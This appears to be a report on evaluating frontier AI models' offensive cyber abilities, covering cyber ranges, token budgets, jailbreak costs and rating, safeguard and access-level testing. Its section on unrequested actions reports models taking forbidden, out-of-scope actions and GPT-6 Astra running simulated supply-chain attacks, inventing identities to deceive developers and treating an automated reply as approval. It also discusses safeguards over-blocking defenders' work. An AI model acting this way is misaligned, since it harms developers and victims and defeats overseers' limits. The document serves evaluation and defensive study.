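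Scores on CyberGym and ExploitBench have risen close to the maximum. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* reports that the best agents solved about 20% of CyberGym when it launched, that Mythos solved 83.1% in April 2026, and that several companies now claim more than 90%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to MindFort's *How good is GPT-6 Astra for cybersecurity* and Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. All three accounts come from security companies, so they are better evidence of the trend than of small differences between products.

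### Cyber ranges

AISI builds its ranges as simulated networks in which a chain of weaknesses leads from an initial foothold to a final goal. The best known, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network that takes 32 steps to complete, from reconnaissance to full control of the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Testers can score the number of steps completed as well as the final result, so the test is still informative when most models fail to reach the goal.

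In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI later received a newer checkpoint (a version saved during the model's development), which finished in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to estimate any of these rates precisely.

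A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first Mythos checkpoint failed it, and the newer one succeeded in three of ten attempts. The first checkpoint got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure was not evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

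Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company's network because they have no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

AISI designed "Zero Energy" to be harder. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on the range and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. The fullest press account, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), describes the network of a fictional research company with separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that blocks suspicious activity on individual machines.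 The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. AISI did not plant a route through the network for the models to find. The models started with a connection but no login, and AISI told them only their objective, which was to gain administrator control of the research section's Windows systems.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11 of its 12 runs, and an unrelated technical fault ended the other. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI also saw both Astra models form hypotheses, test them and build their own tools, which it hadn't seen on earlier ranges.

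Several features of the test made the models' job easier. AISI had disabled their safeguards, as it often does to find the most a model can do. The network had automated protection but no security staff, human or AI, to investigate alarms and remove the intruder. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. An error in the router's settings also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, so the runs mostly tested what the models could do from inside the network. In the next version, AISI plans to run separate tests for models that start outside the network and models that start inside it.

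Other features of the test could have held the models back. The models had no internet access, and according to Help Net Security, AISI thinks a better harness, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results. The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines. Old machines often give attackers an easy way in, while cloud services would have required skills that this test didn't cover.

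The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or get past a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. His reading seems fair, since the result is strong evidence about unmonitored networks but much weaker evidence about monitored ones. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the result can't be used directly as an estimate of uplift.

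Some researchers have started to add defenders to cyber ranges. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), one AI agent attacks and another defends, and both run Claude Opus 4.6. A better defender would lower the attacker's score even if the attacker stayed the same, so a tester who uses a range like this has to report which defender they used and keep it fixed when comparing attackers.

Liu and colleagues tested autonomous attack with an expanded benchmark, PACEbench, which has 32 environments across four scenarios. The agent must find a system's vulnerabilities by itself and produce a working exploit. They use PACEbench to assess the risk that a model runs an attack alone, and Cybench puzzles to assess the risk that it helps a person. The division is sensible, but an AI agent does all the work in the puzzle tests, so they don't directly measure how much a model helps people.

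### Targets with no planted flaw

In *FrontierCyber*, Irregular tests models on real systems. Nobody knows whether these challenges have a solution, whereas the builder of an ordinary cyber range knows that it has one. A model may fail because it lacks skill or because there is nothing to find, so Irregular predicts the difficulty of each challenge before the run.

According to Help Net Security, the prediction takes into account the programming language, how much of the code the model can see, how many people have already searched the system for flaws and how often they found any. It also depends on the number of steps in a working attack and the strength of the defences. Each challenge then goes into one of four bands (Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite). The same flaw can be easier or harder depending on the set-up, as Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* explains. It is harder, for instance, if the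 model can't read the source code.

Partial credit comes from markers such as the uniquely named phone app described earlier. Irregular also plants unique strings of text, files and database entries. Automated checks confirm the clear cases, and human experts judge the doubtful ones. An AI grader also reads the records of each run, using examples that experts have already graded. The markers make the scores more informative, but a human or AI judgement that a model partly succeeded is easier to dispute than a captured flag.

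Real systems also change as companies patch their software and people publish flaws that had been secret. Irregular therefore ties every score to a dated snapshot that records the challenges, software versions, settings and scoring rules. Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same snapshot at the same time. Otherwise, a model tested in September could beat one tested in June only because the answer to a challenge had become public.

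Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two models on one snapshot. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The newer model is clearly better, but the difficulty predictions don't look very accurate. Both models did worst on Elite challenges, but both did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse on Easy ones than on either. The estimates may need improving, or different things may be difficult for AI models than for human engineers. Either way, "39% of Hard challenges" shouldn't be read as a point on a reliable scale.

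GPT-6 Astra also found several zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker). One was in a widely used database system and let the model run its own code on the server. Another was in a browser, but Irregular had turned off its sandbox, a barrier that contains malicious code. On an ordinary computer, an attacker would need a second flaw to get the same result.

In Irregular's other test suites, the average success rate on ten long attack scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On single tasks that tested evasion, the two models scored almost the same, at 51% and 52%. If that result holds up, GPT-6 Astra may be less of an advance against networks monitored by people than the Zero Energy results suggest. Irregular, which did this work with OpenAI, concluded that the model's abilities didn't extend to "fully hardened" targets. AISI also describes Zero Energy as hardened,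 so readers have to check which defences each tester means by the word.

An organisation can use its own systems as the target. AISI did this with its cloud platform, and a model found a five-step path that would let an ordinary user reach other users' data. The tokens for that attack cost under £150, and those for the whole project cost under £1,000. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the path. The system's owner can use such a result immediately to block the path, but one success on one platform isn't enough to rank models or estimate how often they would succeed elsewhere.

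### Cyber time horizons

Success rates from different tests are hard to combine, so AISI also expresses ability as a length of time. A model's 80% time horizon is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the method. To find how long each puzzle in its suite takes a human, AISI timed experts on just over a third of the puzzles and used experts' estimates for the rest. Each model attempts the puzzles with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

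From the results, AISI fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% for short tasks to near zero for long ones. A simple version is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With invented values of h = 4 hours and k = 1, the chance reaches 80% at one hour, so the 80% horizon is one hour. With k = 2, it is two hours. In AISI's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. It may still fail some five-minute tasks and solve some that take an hour, because AI models and people find different things hard.

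AISI measures progress by fitting an exponential curve to the best models over time and calculating how long the horizon takes to double. In November 2025 it estimated 8 months, and in February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. At the first rate the horizon grows about 2.8 times in a year, and at the second it grows nearly six times.

AISI treats the change as a real acceleration. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, so it doesn't depend on a single outlier. Research on software engineering by METR, a non-profit, implies a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. But the starting date of a fit can change the estimate a lot. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm Lyptus Research found a doubling time of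 9.8 months measured from 2019, and 5.7 months measured from 2024.

Then the tests became too easy. The longest task in the suite takes a human 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth whenever AISI removed the limit. Without enough failures, the curve can't be fitted precisely where success begins to fall, and these models failed so rarely that a horizon of 20 hours fits the data about as well as one of 100. AISI could tell that both models were well above the old trend, but not how far above, or whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

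### How the token budget changes the result

The limit of 2.5 million tokens keeps scores comparable from year to year, but it substantially understates what the models can do. AISI and Irregular found that models released since November 2025 could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is a little over four doublings, so if each added five points, the same model would score about 22 points higher.

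AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives most of the figures below.

| What AISI measured | Effect of the token budget |
|---|---|
| 80% horizon of the best models | About 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens, 14 hours with 50 million |
| 80% horizon of one recent model | About 40 minutes with 2.5 million, 4 hours with 50 million |
| Tasks in the puzzle suite | About 8% solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million |
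| The Last Ones | No model finished with less than 30 million |

The 14-hour figure needs some caution because it exceeds the 12-hour maximum that AISI gave for its tasks. Unless AISI has added longer tasks, the figure comes from extending the curve beyond the data. The direction is much better supported, because tasks that take people longer also need more tokens. A low token limit therefore cuts off the hardest tasks first and makes a model look as though it can't do them.

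The token budget also affects how fast AI appears to improve. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a low limit makes the gap between them look smaller. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A government that planned around the low-budget trend would expect dangerous abilities later than they will arrive.

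No single inference compute budget is right for every purpose. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that large budgets are informative about well-funded attackers and small ones about attackers with little money. They recommend reporting a curve of scores across budgets and comparing models at the same budget. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the score is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

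Many criminals can afford even a large token budget. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy used at least 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 50 million would have made at least half of its successful runs fail. But the median run cost only $168, so the ransomware gang in the earlier scenario, with about $1 million, could pay for thousands of such runs.

Irregular suggests another measure, cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If two of ten $40 runs succeed, the cost per success is $200. The figure is high when the token budget is very small, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already gone wrong. An assessor can use the lowest cost per success to estimate how many successful attacks a group could afford.

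### When models outgrow a test

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that public cyber benchmarks were already "useless" by late 2025. Armadin sells AI-driven attack testing and had improved its agents with extra training and human expertise, so its results reflect what a skilled team can get from a model more than what the model can do alone.

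A saturated test can still show that a cheaper or openly available model has caught up with last year's best, which matters a great deal if anyone can download the model. Its success rates can't measure progress among the most capable models, but testers can sometimes recover some of that information by recording other results, such as time and cost. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but the newer one needed less than half the time and money.

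AISI is responding with harder ranges and active defences, and Irregular with open targets. These should last longer, although AISI expected the same of Zero Energy. Average scores also need careful reading, because AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. An assessor who cares about a particular stage of an attack should therefore look at the tasks for that stage, even when a new model has a higher overall score.

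### The settings behind a score

A score means little to anyone who doesn't know how the tester got it. Each setting below can change the score enough to alter a decision about a model.

| Setting | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact checkpoint | Two checkpoints of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones three times and six times out of ten |
| Safeguards | On or off, and which ones | AISI turned them off for Zero Energy, but ordinary users get the model with them on |
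| Harness | The tools, memory and instructions | With an attack harness, the model that Booz Allen had ranked 15th matched the leader |
| Token budget | The limit, the amount used, and any limit on time or steps | The best models' horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14 with a larger budget |
| Number of attempts | The number of runs, and whether the score is an average or counts any success | A model that succeeds in 30% of runs has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten |
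| Hints | What the tester told the model, where it started, and whether it learned if its answers were right | The router error let the models skip the outer part of Zero Energy |
| Defenders | Automated tools, people or AI agents, and whether alarms counted against the model | Nobody responded to the intruder in The Last Ones, Cooling Tower or Zero Energy |

The number of attempts is easy to misreport. Irregular says that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of its 22 single tasks "at least once", which doesn't mean it can solve 91% of them reliably. Occasional success is enough for an attacker who can retry unnoticed, but not for one who will be caught after a single failure. "One attempt" also needs a definition, because a single run can include many answers. In their tests outside cybersecurity, McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers in a single run, and in one version they told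 it after each answer whether it was right.

A proper report of the Zero Energy result would therefore read along these lines: GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards disabled and no internet access, took control of the research section of a small simulated network in 12 of 12 runs. It started with access to internal systems but no login, and received no hints. The network had automated protection but no security staff. The model used a median of 73.1 million tokens. The report should also describe the harness and state the token limit.

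## Measuring safeguards, access and unrequested actions

AISI had disabled the cyber safeguards on the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that took control of Zero Energy, and customers can't buy that version. AISI cautioned in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results don't reflect how the models perform in public deployment. The safeguards on the product customers can buy need separate tests.

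In the earlier damage example, safeguards left 20 of 100 criminal groups with access to the model and cut the added harm from $80 million to $16 million. A capability score can't show whether 20 or 90 groups would still have access. To estimate that number, an assessor needs to know how often the safeguards stop misuse, what an attacker gains when they fail, who can get a less restricted version, and how soon the developer notices misuse.

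### How often the safeguards hold

Developers usually combine several safeguards. Anthropic protects Claude Fable 5 with safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring (later review of usage records). A tester who attacks only the classifiers will overstate how easily a criminal could misuse the product, because the model may still refuse a request that the classifiers let through.

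The share of harmful requests that the safeguards block is the obvious thing to measure, but it can be misleading. According to the Indian newspaper Business Standard, Anthropic tested its Constitutional Classifiers, which check prompts and answers for restricted content, with 10,000 jailbreak prompts. The success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. But attackers can try again. If every try had an independent 4.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries would be

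1 − 0.956²⁰ = 59%.

Real attempts aren't independent, since an approach that has failed once will often fail again, so the true figure could be much lower. A useful report would still give both the success rate per request and the success rate for an attacker with a stated number of attempts.

FAR.AI measures how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as cyber. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), its researchers ran 1,500 attacks against each of four models, using publicly documented techniques. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending about $14,200 on the search.

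With no successes in 1,500 attacks, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about one in 500. That limit applies only to attacks like the ones FAR.AI tried, and a skilled attacker may invent a different kind. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI presents its standard for safeguards as a minimum, and says that meeting it doesn't make a model secure.

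Differences in safeguard strength between models also limit what any one developer can achieve. If a criminal can get the same help from a competitor's model for $58, a developer that makes its own safeguards ten times as strong may prevent very little harm. Stronger safeguards have a much larger benefit when the developer's model can do things that weakly protected models can't.

### Blocking too much

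A model that refuses every request about security would score perfectly on a misuse test but be useless to network defenders. Anthropic's classifiers sort cyber requests into four groups.

| Group | Examples | What Anthropic intends for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, stealing data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block for now |
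| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

Anthropic blocks part of the low-risk group on purpose. It calls this the "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A larger margin catches more disguised attacks but also turns away honest users more often.

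Testers therefore need to measure both kinds of error. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of more than 1,010 harmful prompts, pairs each one with a similar but harmless prompt. It scores each model separately on its tendency to produce harmful answers and its tendency to refuse harmless requests. It covers political violence, criminal and financial activity, and weapons such as chemical and nuclear ones, so its scores are little use for judging cyber safeguards. But the method would transfer well, since a tester could pair a request to break into a stranger's server with a request to secure one's own.

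Excessive blocking has already hindered defenders. *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, 2026) reports that the guardrails of American frontier models interfered with Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 attack on its systems, and the company turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. One case can't show how often this happens, but a developer that reports only how many attacks it blocked leaves out any interference with defensive work.

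### What a successful jailbreak yields

Jailbreaks differ widely in how much they help an attacker. One might only unlock information that any search engine would find, while another gives a criminal access to nearly everything the model can do. Many developers and testers already grade jailbreaks, but each has its own system. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published a draft of a common system, version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework.

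Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four components, each scored from 0 to 3. The first two measure severity and the other two measure likelihood.

| Component | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | The model attacks about as well as it would without safeguards |
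| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one action or target and can't be adapted | It works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | A highly knowledgeable person has to steer the model | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a great deal of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

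The assessor adds the scores and converts the total into a grade from low to critical. The Forum also uses capability gain to set both a ceiling and a floor on the grade. The ceiling stops a jailbreak that gives an attacker no new options from getting a high grade just because it is famous and easy to use. The floor presumably stops a very powerful jailbreak from getting a low grade just because it is hard to find.

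A hypothetical jailbreak, described here only by its effects, makes a model as good at finding unknown software flaws as it would be without safeguards. It also makes the model write malware. The researcher who found the jailbreak spent heavily on the search, and an expert has to guide the model throughout. The scores would change as follows.

| Situation | Gain | Scope | Deployment | Discovery | Sum |
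|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher has just found it | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Someone publishes it | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| A criminal builds a tool that lets novices use it | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Anyone can now download another model with the same abilities and no safeguards | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The sum is 9 both after publication and at the end, but only the first situation is an emergency for the developer. By the end, a criminal has no reason to use the jailbreak, and the zero for capability gain keeps the final grade low whatever the other three scores are. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with a zero can still be harmful, and that the developer should deal with it through ordinary policies and security ratings.

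In the last row, the jailbreak hasn't changed, but its capability gain has fallen because better alternatives have raised the baseline. Anthropic, which proposed a similar scale in July 2026, illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious. Today it would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic's scale differs in treating the total as a minimum, which assessors may raise (for example, when the developer has no quick fix) but never lower.

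A moving baseline is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but a poor way to track danger over the years, because a jailbreak that scores zero in 2028 might unlock more capability than one that scores three in 2026. Assessors could avoid this confusion by recording the date of each grade and the models used as the baseline.

The capability scale, as Tom's Hardware describes it, also uses two different baselines. The bottom end compares the jailbroken model with other available tools, while the top end compares it with the same model without safeguards. A jailbreak that fully unlocks a mediocre model could therefore fit both descriptions. The ceiling suggests that it should score zero, but the final version should state which score applies.

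The Forum is taking comments on the draft framework until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then. It also plans to test the draft on different jailbreaks. Those tests should show whether two assessors give the same jailbreak the same score. Agreement will be hardest on "ease of deployment", because that score depends on what each assessor considers a novice.

### How fast the developer notices

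If safeguards fail to block an attack, the developer can still cut it short by detecting the misuse and closing the account. The useful measurements of this are the share of misuse the developer detects and the time from the first harmful request to when it cuts off access. Scale AI's benchmark and FAR.AI's search costs don't measure either of these.

The Zero Energy runs show roughly how quickly a developer would need to detect an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours. If a developer reviews suspicious accounts every 24 hours and never misses an attack that is under way, an attack of that length starting at a random time has about a 64% chance of being caught, so more than a third of such attacks would finish before a review. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so at least one review would always fall within an attack of that length. A review schedule that was adequate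 for the older model could therefore be inadequate for the newer one, even if the safeguards had not changed.

Even slow monitoring is useful, because the developer can warn the victim, ban the account and learn about a jailbreak it had missed. Attackers who need many tries to get past the classifiers are also easier to notice, although they may spread their attempts over several accounts. A tester can check the monitoring by having a red team misuse the product without telling the monitoring staff, then recording how long the staff take to respond.

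### Access levels

Security professionals do the things in Anthropic's high-risk group as part of their daily work. Whether these actions are criminal depends on who does them and with whose permission, which a classifier that sees only text can't reliably determine. Anthropic says it expects to block requests for them until it has better ways to give access only to people it knows are legitimate.

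The usual approach is staged access, in which the public gets the model with strict safeguards and vetted users, such as security companies or power grid operators, get stronger cyber functions. OpenAI argues in its October 2026 policy proposals that defenders have a brief "window" in which advanced AI could give them an advantage, and that developers and governments should give them access to the technology.

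Each access level needs its own assessment, because the same model now has different safeguards and users at each level. In a hypothetical example, a million people use the public version, and one in 10,000 is a criminal. The safeguards stop 98% of these 100 criminals, so two get the stronger functions. Another 5,000 people have vetted access, and criminals control one in 1,000 of these accounts because they lied in the application or stole a password. Nothing blocks these five criminals, so more criminals get the stronger functions through vetted access than through the public version, even though the vetted group is 200 times smaller.

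The assessor should concentrate on jailbreaks and false refusals when testing the public version, while vetting quality, account security and monitoring speed probably matter more for the vetted version. The safeguards-off capability score also describes the vetted version much better than the public one, though how closely depends on how many restrictions the developer has lifted. A result is therefore incomplete unless it names both the model and the access level, and a good result for the public version shouldn't count as approval of the vetted one.

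The Jailbreak Rating Framework only partly accounts for access. A jailbreak that works only from a privileged account would score low on ease of discovery, since few people could find it. That score is reasonable for the public version, but every user of the vetted version already has a privileged account, so the assessor should probably score ease of discovery again for that version.

### Open-weight models

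Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so anyone can download the model and run it. An attacker can train the refusals out of it and run it without the developer's classifiers. The developer can't see what the attacker does, close an account or take back a copy. The score with safeguards off therefore approximates the capability an attacker gets, and the assessor should ignore refusals when estimating misuse by any attacker able to remove them.

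The best open-weight models are slightly less capable than the best closed ones. In tests AISI published in summer 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI and CAISI also found that Kimi K3, another open-weight model, trailed the leading American closed models.

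If the gap stays this small, safeguards on a closed model mostly delay the spread of its abilities. A delay of a few months can still be valuable when defenders use it to find and patch flaws. But an assessor who credits those safeguards with preventing harm for years would be exaggerating. Releasing an open-weight model also changes the baseline for every closed model with similar abilities, as in the last row of the jailbreak example.

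Developers can try to keep a model from learning dangerous abilities by removing certain material from its training data. AISI tested this on open-weight protein models and found it effective, though the effect may not last if someone trains the model further. Filtering the data may work less well for cyber because the skills needed to attack software overlap heavily with ordinary programming.

Built-in safeguards are still useful to an honest organisation that runs an open-weight model itself, because it has no reason to remove them, as Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter points out in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. In Gray Swan's tests of hidden malicious instructions, attackers compromised Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 2.3% for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon. These figures are relevant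 to hijacking but don't help much with estimating what a criminal could do with a downloaded copy.

### Actions nobody requested

OpenAI says that for models as capable as GPT-6 Astra, it has to guard against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. Jailbreak tests don't help with the second, so testers give the model a legitimate task, set limits, and count the runs in which it exceeds them.

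AISI has done this in its ordinary cyber tests, counting a run as cheating if the model takes an out-of-scope or explicitly forbidden action to reach its goal. Every model it tested attempted such actions at least sometimes, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios.

In September 2026, AISI published a test for more serious behaviour. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI researchers asked the model to complete a cyber evaluation and watched whether it would launch a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with software that the victim will later install. They modelled the test on recent incidents, some of which had affected real systems. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), other language models simulated the whole environment, including what appeared to be the internet. AISI also switched off the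 cyber classifiers that normally block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 6.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 29.2% of the time. GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to simulated open-source projects. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, the model still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

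GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A clear "no" might have produced a lower rate of unrequested actions. A company that runs agents overnight with nobody to answer their questions may be closer to AISI's set-up than one whose staff reply.

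These results are good evidence that GPT-6 Astra will sometimes attack outside its limits under these conditions, and that it did so more often than its predecessors. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary use, because few customers ask an agent to complete a hacking evaluation and the public version has its classifiers on. Because other models simulated the targets, a completed attack doesn't show that the same steps would work against real developers.

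AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation. The model may have noticed signs that its surroundings weren't real and behaved differently as a result. This could raise or lower the rate, since a model might take more risks when it thinks nobody can get hurt, or fewer when it suspects a test. After reading the transcripts and comparing them with earlier incidents, AISI concluded that the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

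To estimate a rate for ordinary use, an assessor would need at least two more numbers. Suppose that one agent job in 10,000 puts the model in a comparable situation, that it then attacks 29.2% of the time, and that the classifiers miss 5% of the attacks. The first and last figures are invented. The result is

0.0001 × 0.292 × 0.05 ≈ 1.5 attacks per million jobs.

That rate is about 200,000 times lower than AISI's, but it would still mean 15 attacks a day if customers ran ten million jobs a day. The first number is the hardest to find, and only developers have the usage records needed to estimate it.

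OpenAI's own test ranked the same two models in the opposite order. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model exceeds its assigned scope. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48.2% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Gooding points out that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the independent findings that made GPT-6 Astra look worse.

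Both results could be correct because they come from different situations. OpenAI built its test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so GPT-6 Astra may have learned to avoid that particular mistake without becoming more careful in general. OpenAI acknowledged in a later addition to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. A buyer who saw only one of the results would think either that the problem was solved (0%) or that it had got worse (29.2%).

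An assessor should report unrequested actions separately for each situation, along with the instructions the model was given, the safeguards in place and the replies it received, and should be wary of any single rate for a model. Even a long list of situations will have gaps. AISI based its scenarios on past incidents, and it says that how to find kinds of failure no earlier model has shown is an urgent and open technical question.

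## Checking that the scores mean what they say

OpenAI's and AISI's conflicting results on unrequested action may both be accurate, but neither test can measure "staying within limits" in general. Test designers call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. The "construct" is the quality being tested, which nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or the ability to break into a company's network. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading AI conferences, warns that a high score on a benchmark with low construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading. It includes a checklist for benchmark developers.

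Governments have started to publish advice on this too. In January 2026, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and reporting the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union, built on the draft in July with *Best Practice* (2026). It recommends that evaluators write down why they are testing, define what they are measuring in terms someone could check, state what they have left out, and measure separate skills separately. An evaluator following this advice would replace "offensive cyber capability" with something like "gains administrator control of a small Windows network, starting from an employee's login, with automated defences but no security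 staff".

The Network's guide is mainly about automated tests of what models can do. It leaves agents, safeguards, unrequested behaviour and studies of human uplift mostly to other documents, although it says many of its practices also suit agents. A cyber tool has to cover all of these, so its builder can't rely on the guide alone.

The builder can check that the tasks cover the threat scenarios, that each task works, that the grader agrees with experts, and that the score rises only when the ability rises. The last check takes the most work because many things other than ability can raise or lower a score.

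| Failure | Usual effect on the score | Sign | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model saw the tasks in training | Too high | It knows details that the task doesn't give | Hidden or newly written tasks of equal difficulty |
| Broken tasks | Usually too low | Good models keep failing the same tasks | An expert solves every task; reviewers audit the results |
| Weak elicitation | Too low | A small change to the prompt or harness raises the score a lot | A second team tries; the tester raises the token budget |
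| Refusal read as inability | Too low | Empty or half-hearted attempts | The same tasks with safeguards on and off |
| Cheating | Too high | Success by an unexpected route | Review of the transcripts |
| The model recognises a test | Either way | It mentions a test in its reasoning | The same task in varied or more realistic settings |

Failures that lower the score are especially dangerous in a risk tool. A company advertising its coding assistant has a reason to look for them, because they make its product look worse, but a developer that wants to clear a model for release has much less reason to do so.

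### Coverage of the threat scenarios

To check coverage, the builder can go through the list of attack stages and note which tasks test each one. The International Network suggests recording whether a benchmark measures the construct directly, is only related to it, or predicts a later outcome. In the earlier ransomware scenario, BountyBench measures the break-in fairly directly, while Cybench is only related to the encryption. Two security experts could independently assign the tasks to stages. If they often disagree, the builder probably hasn't defined the stages well enough.

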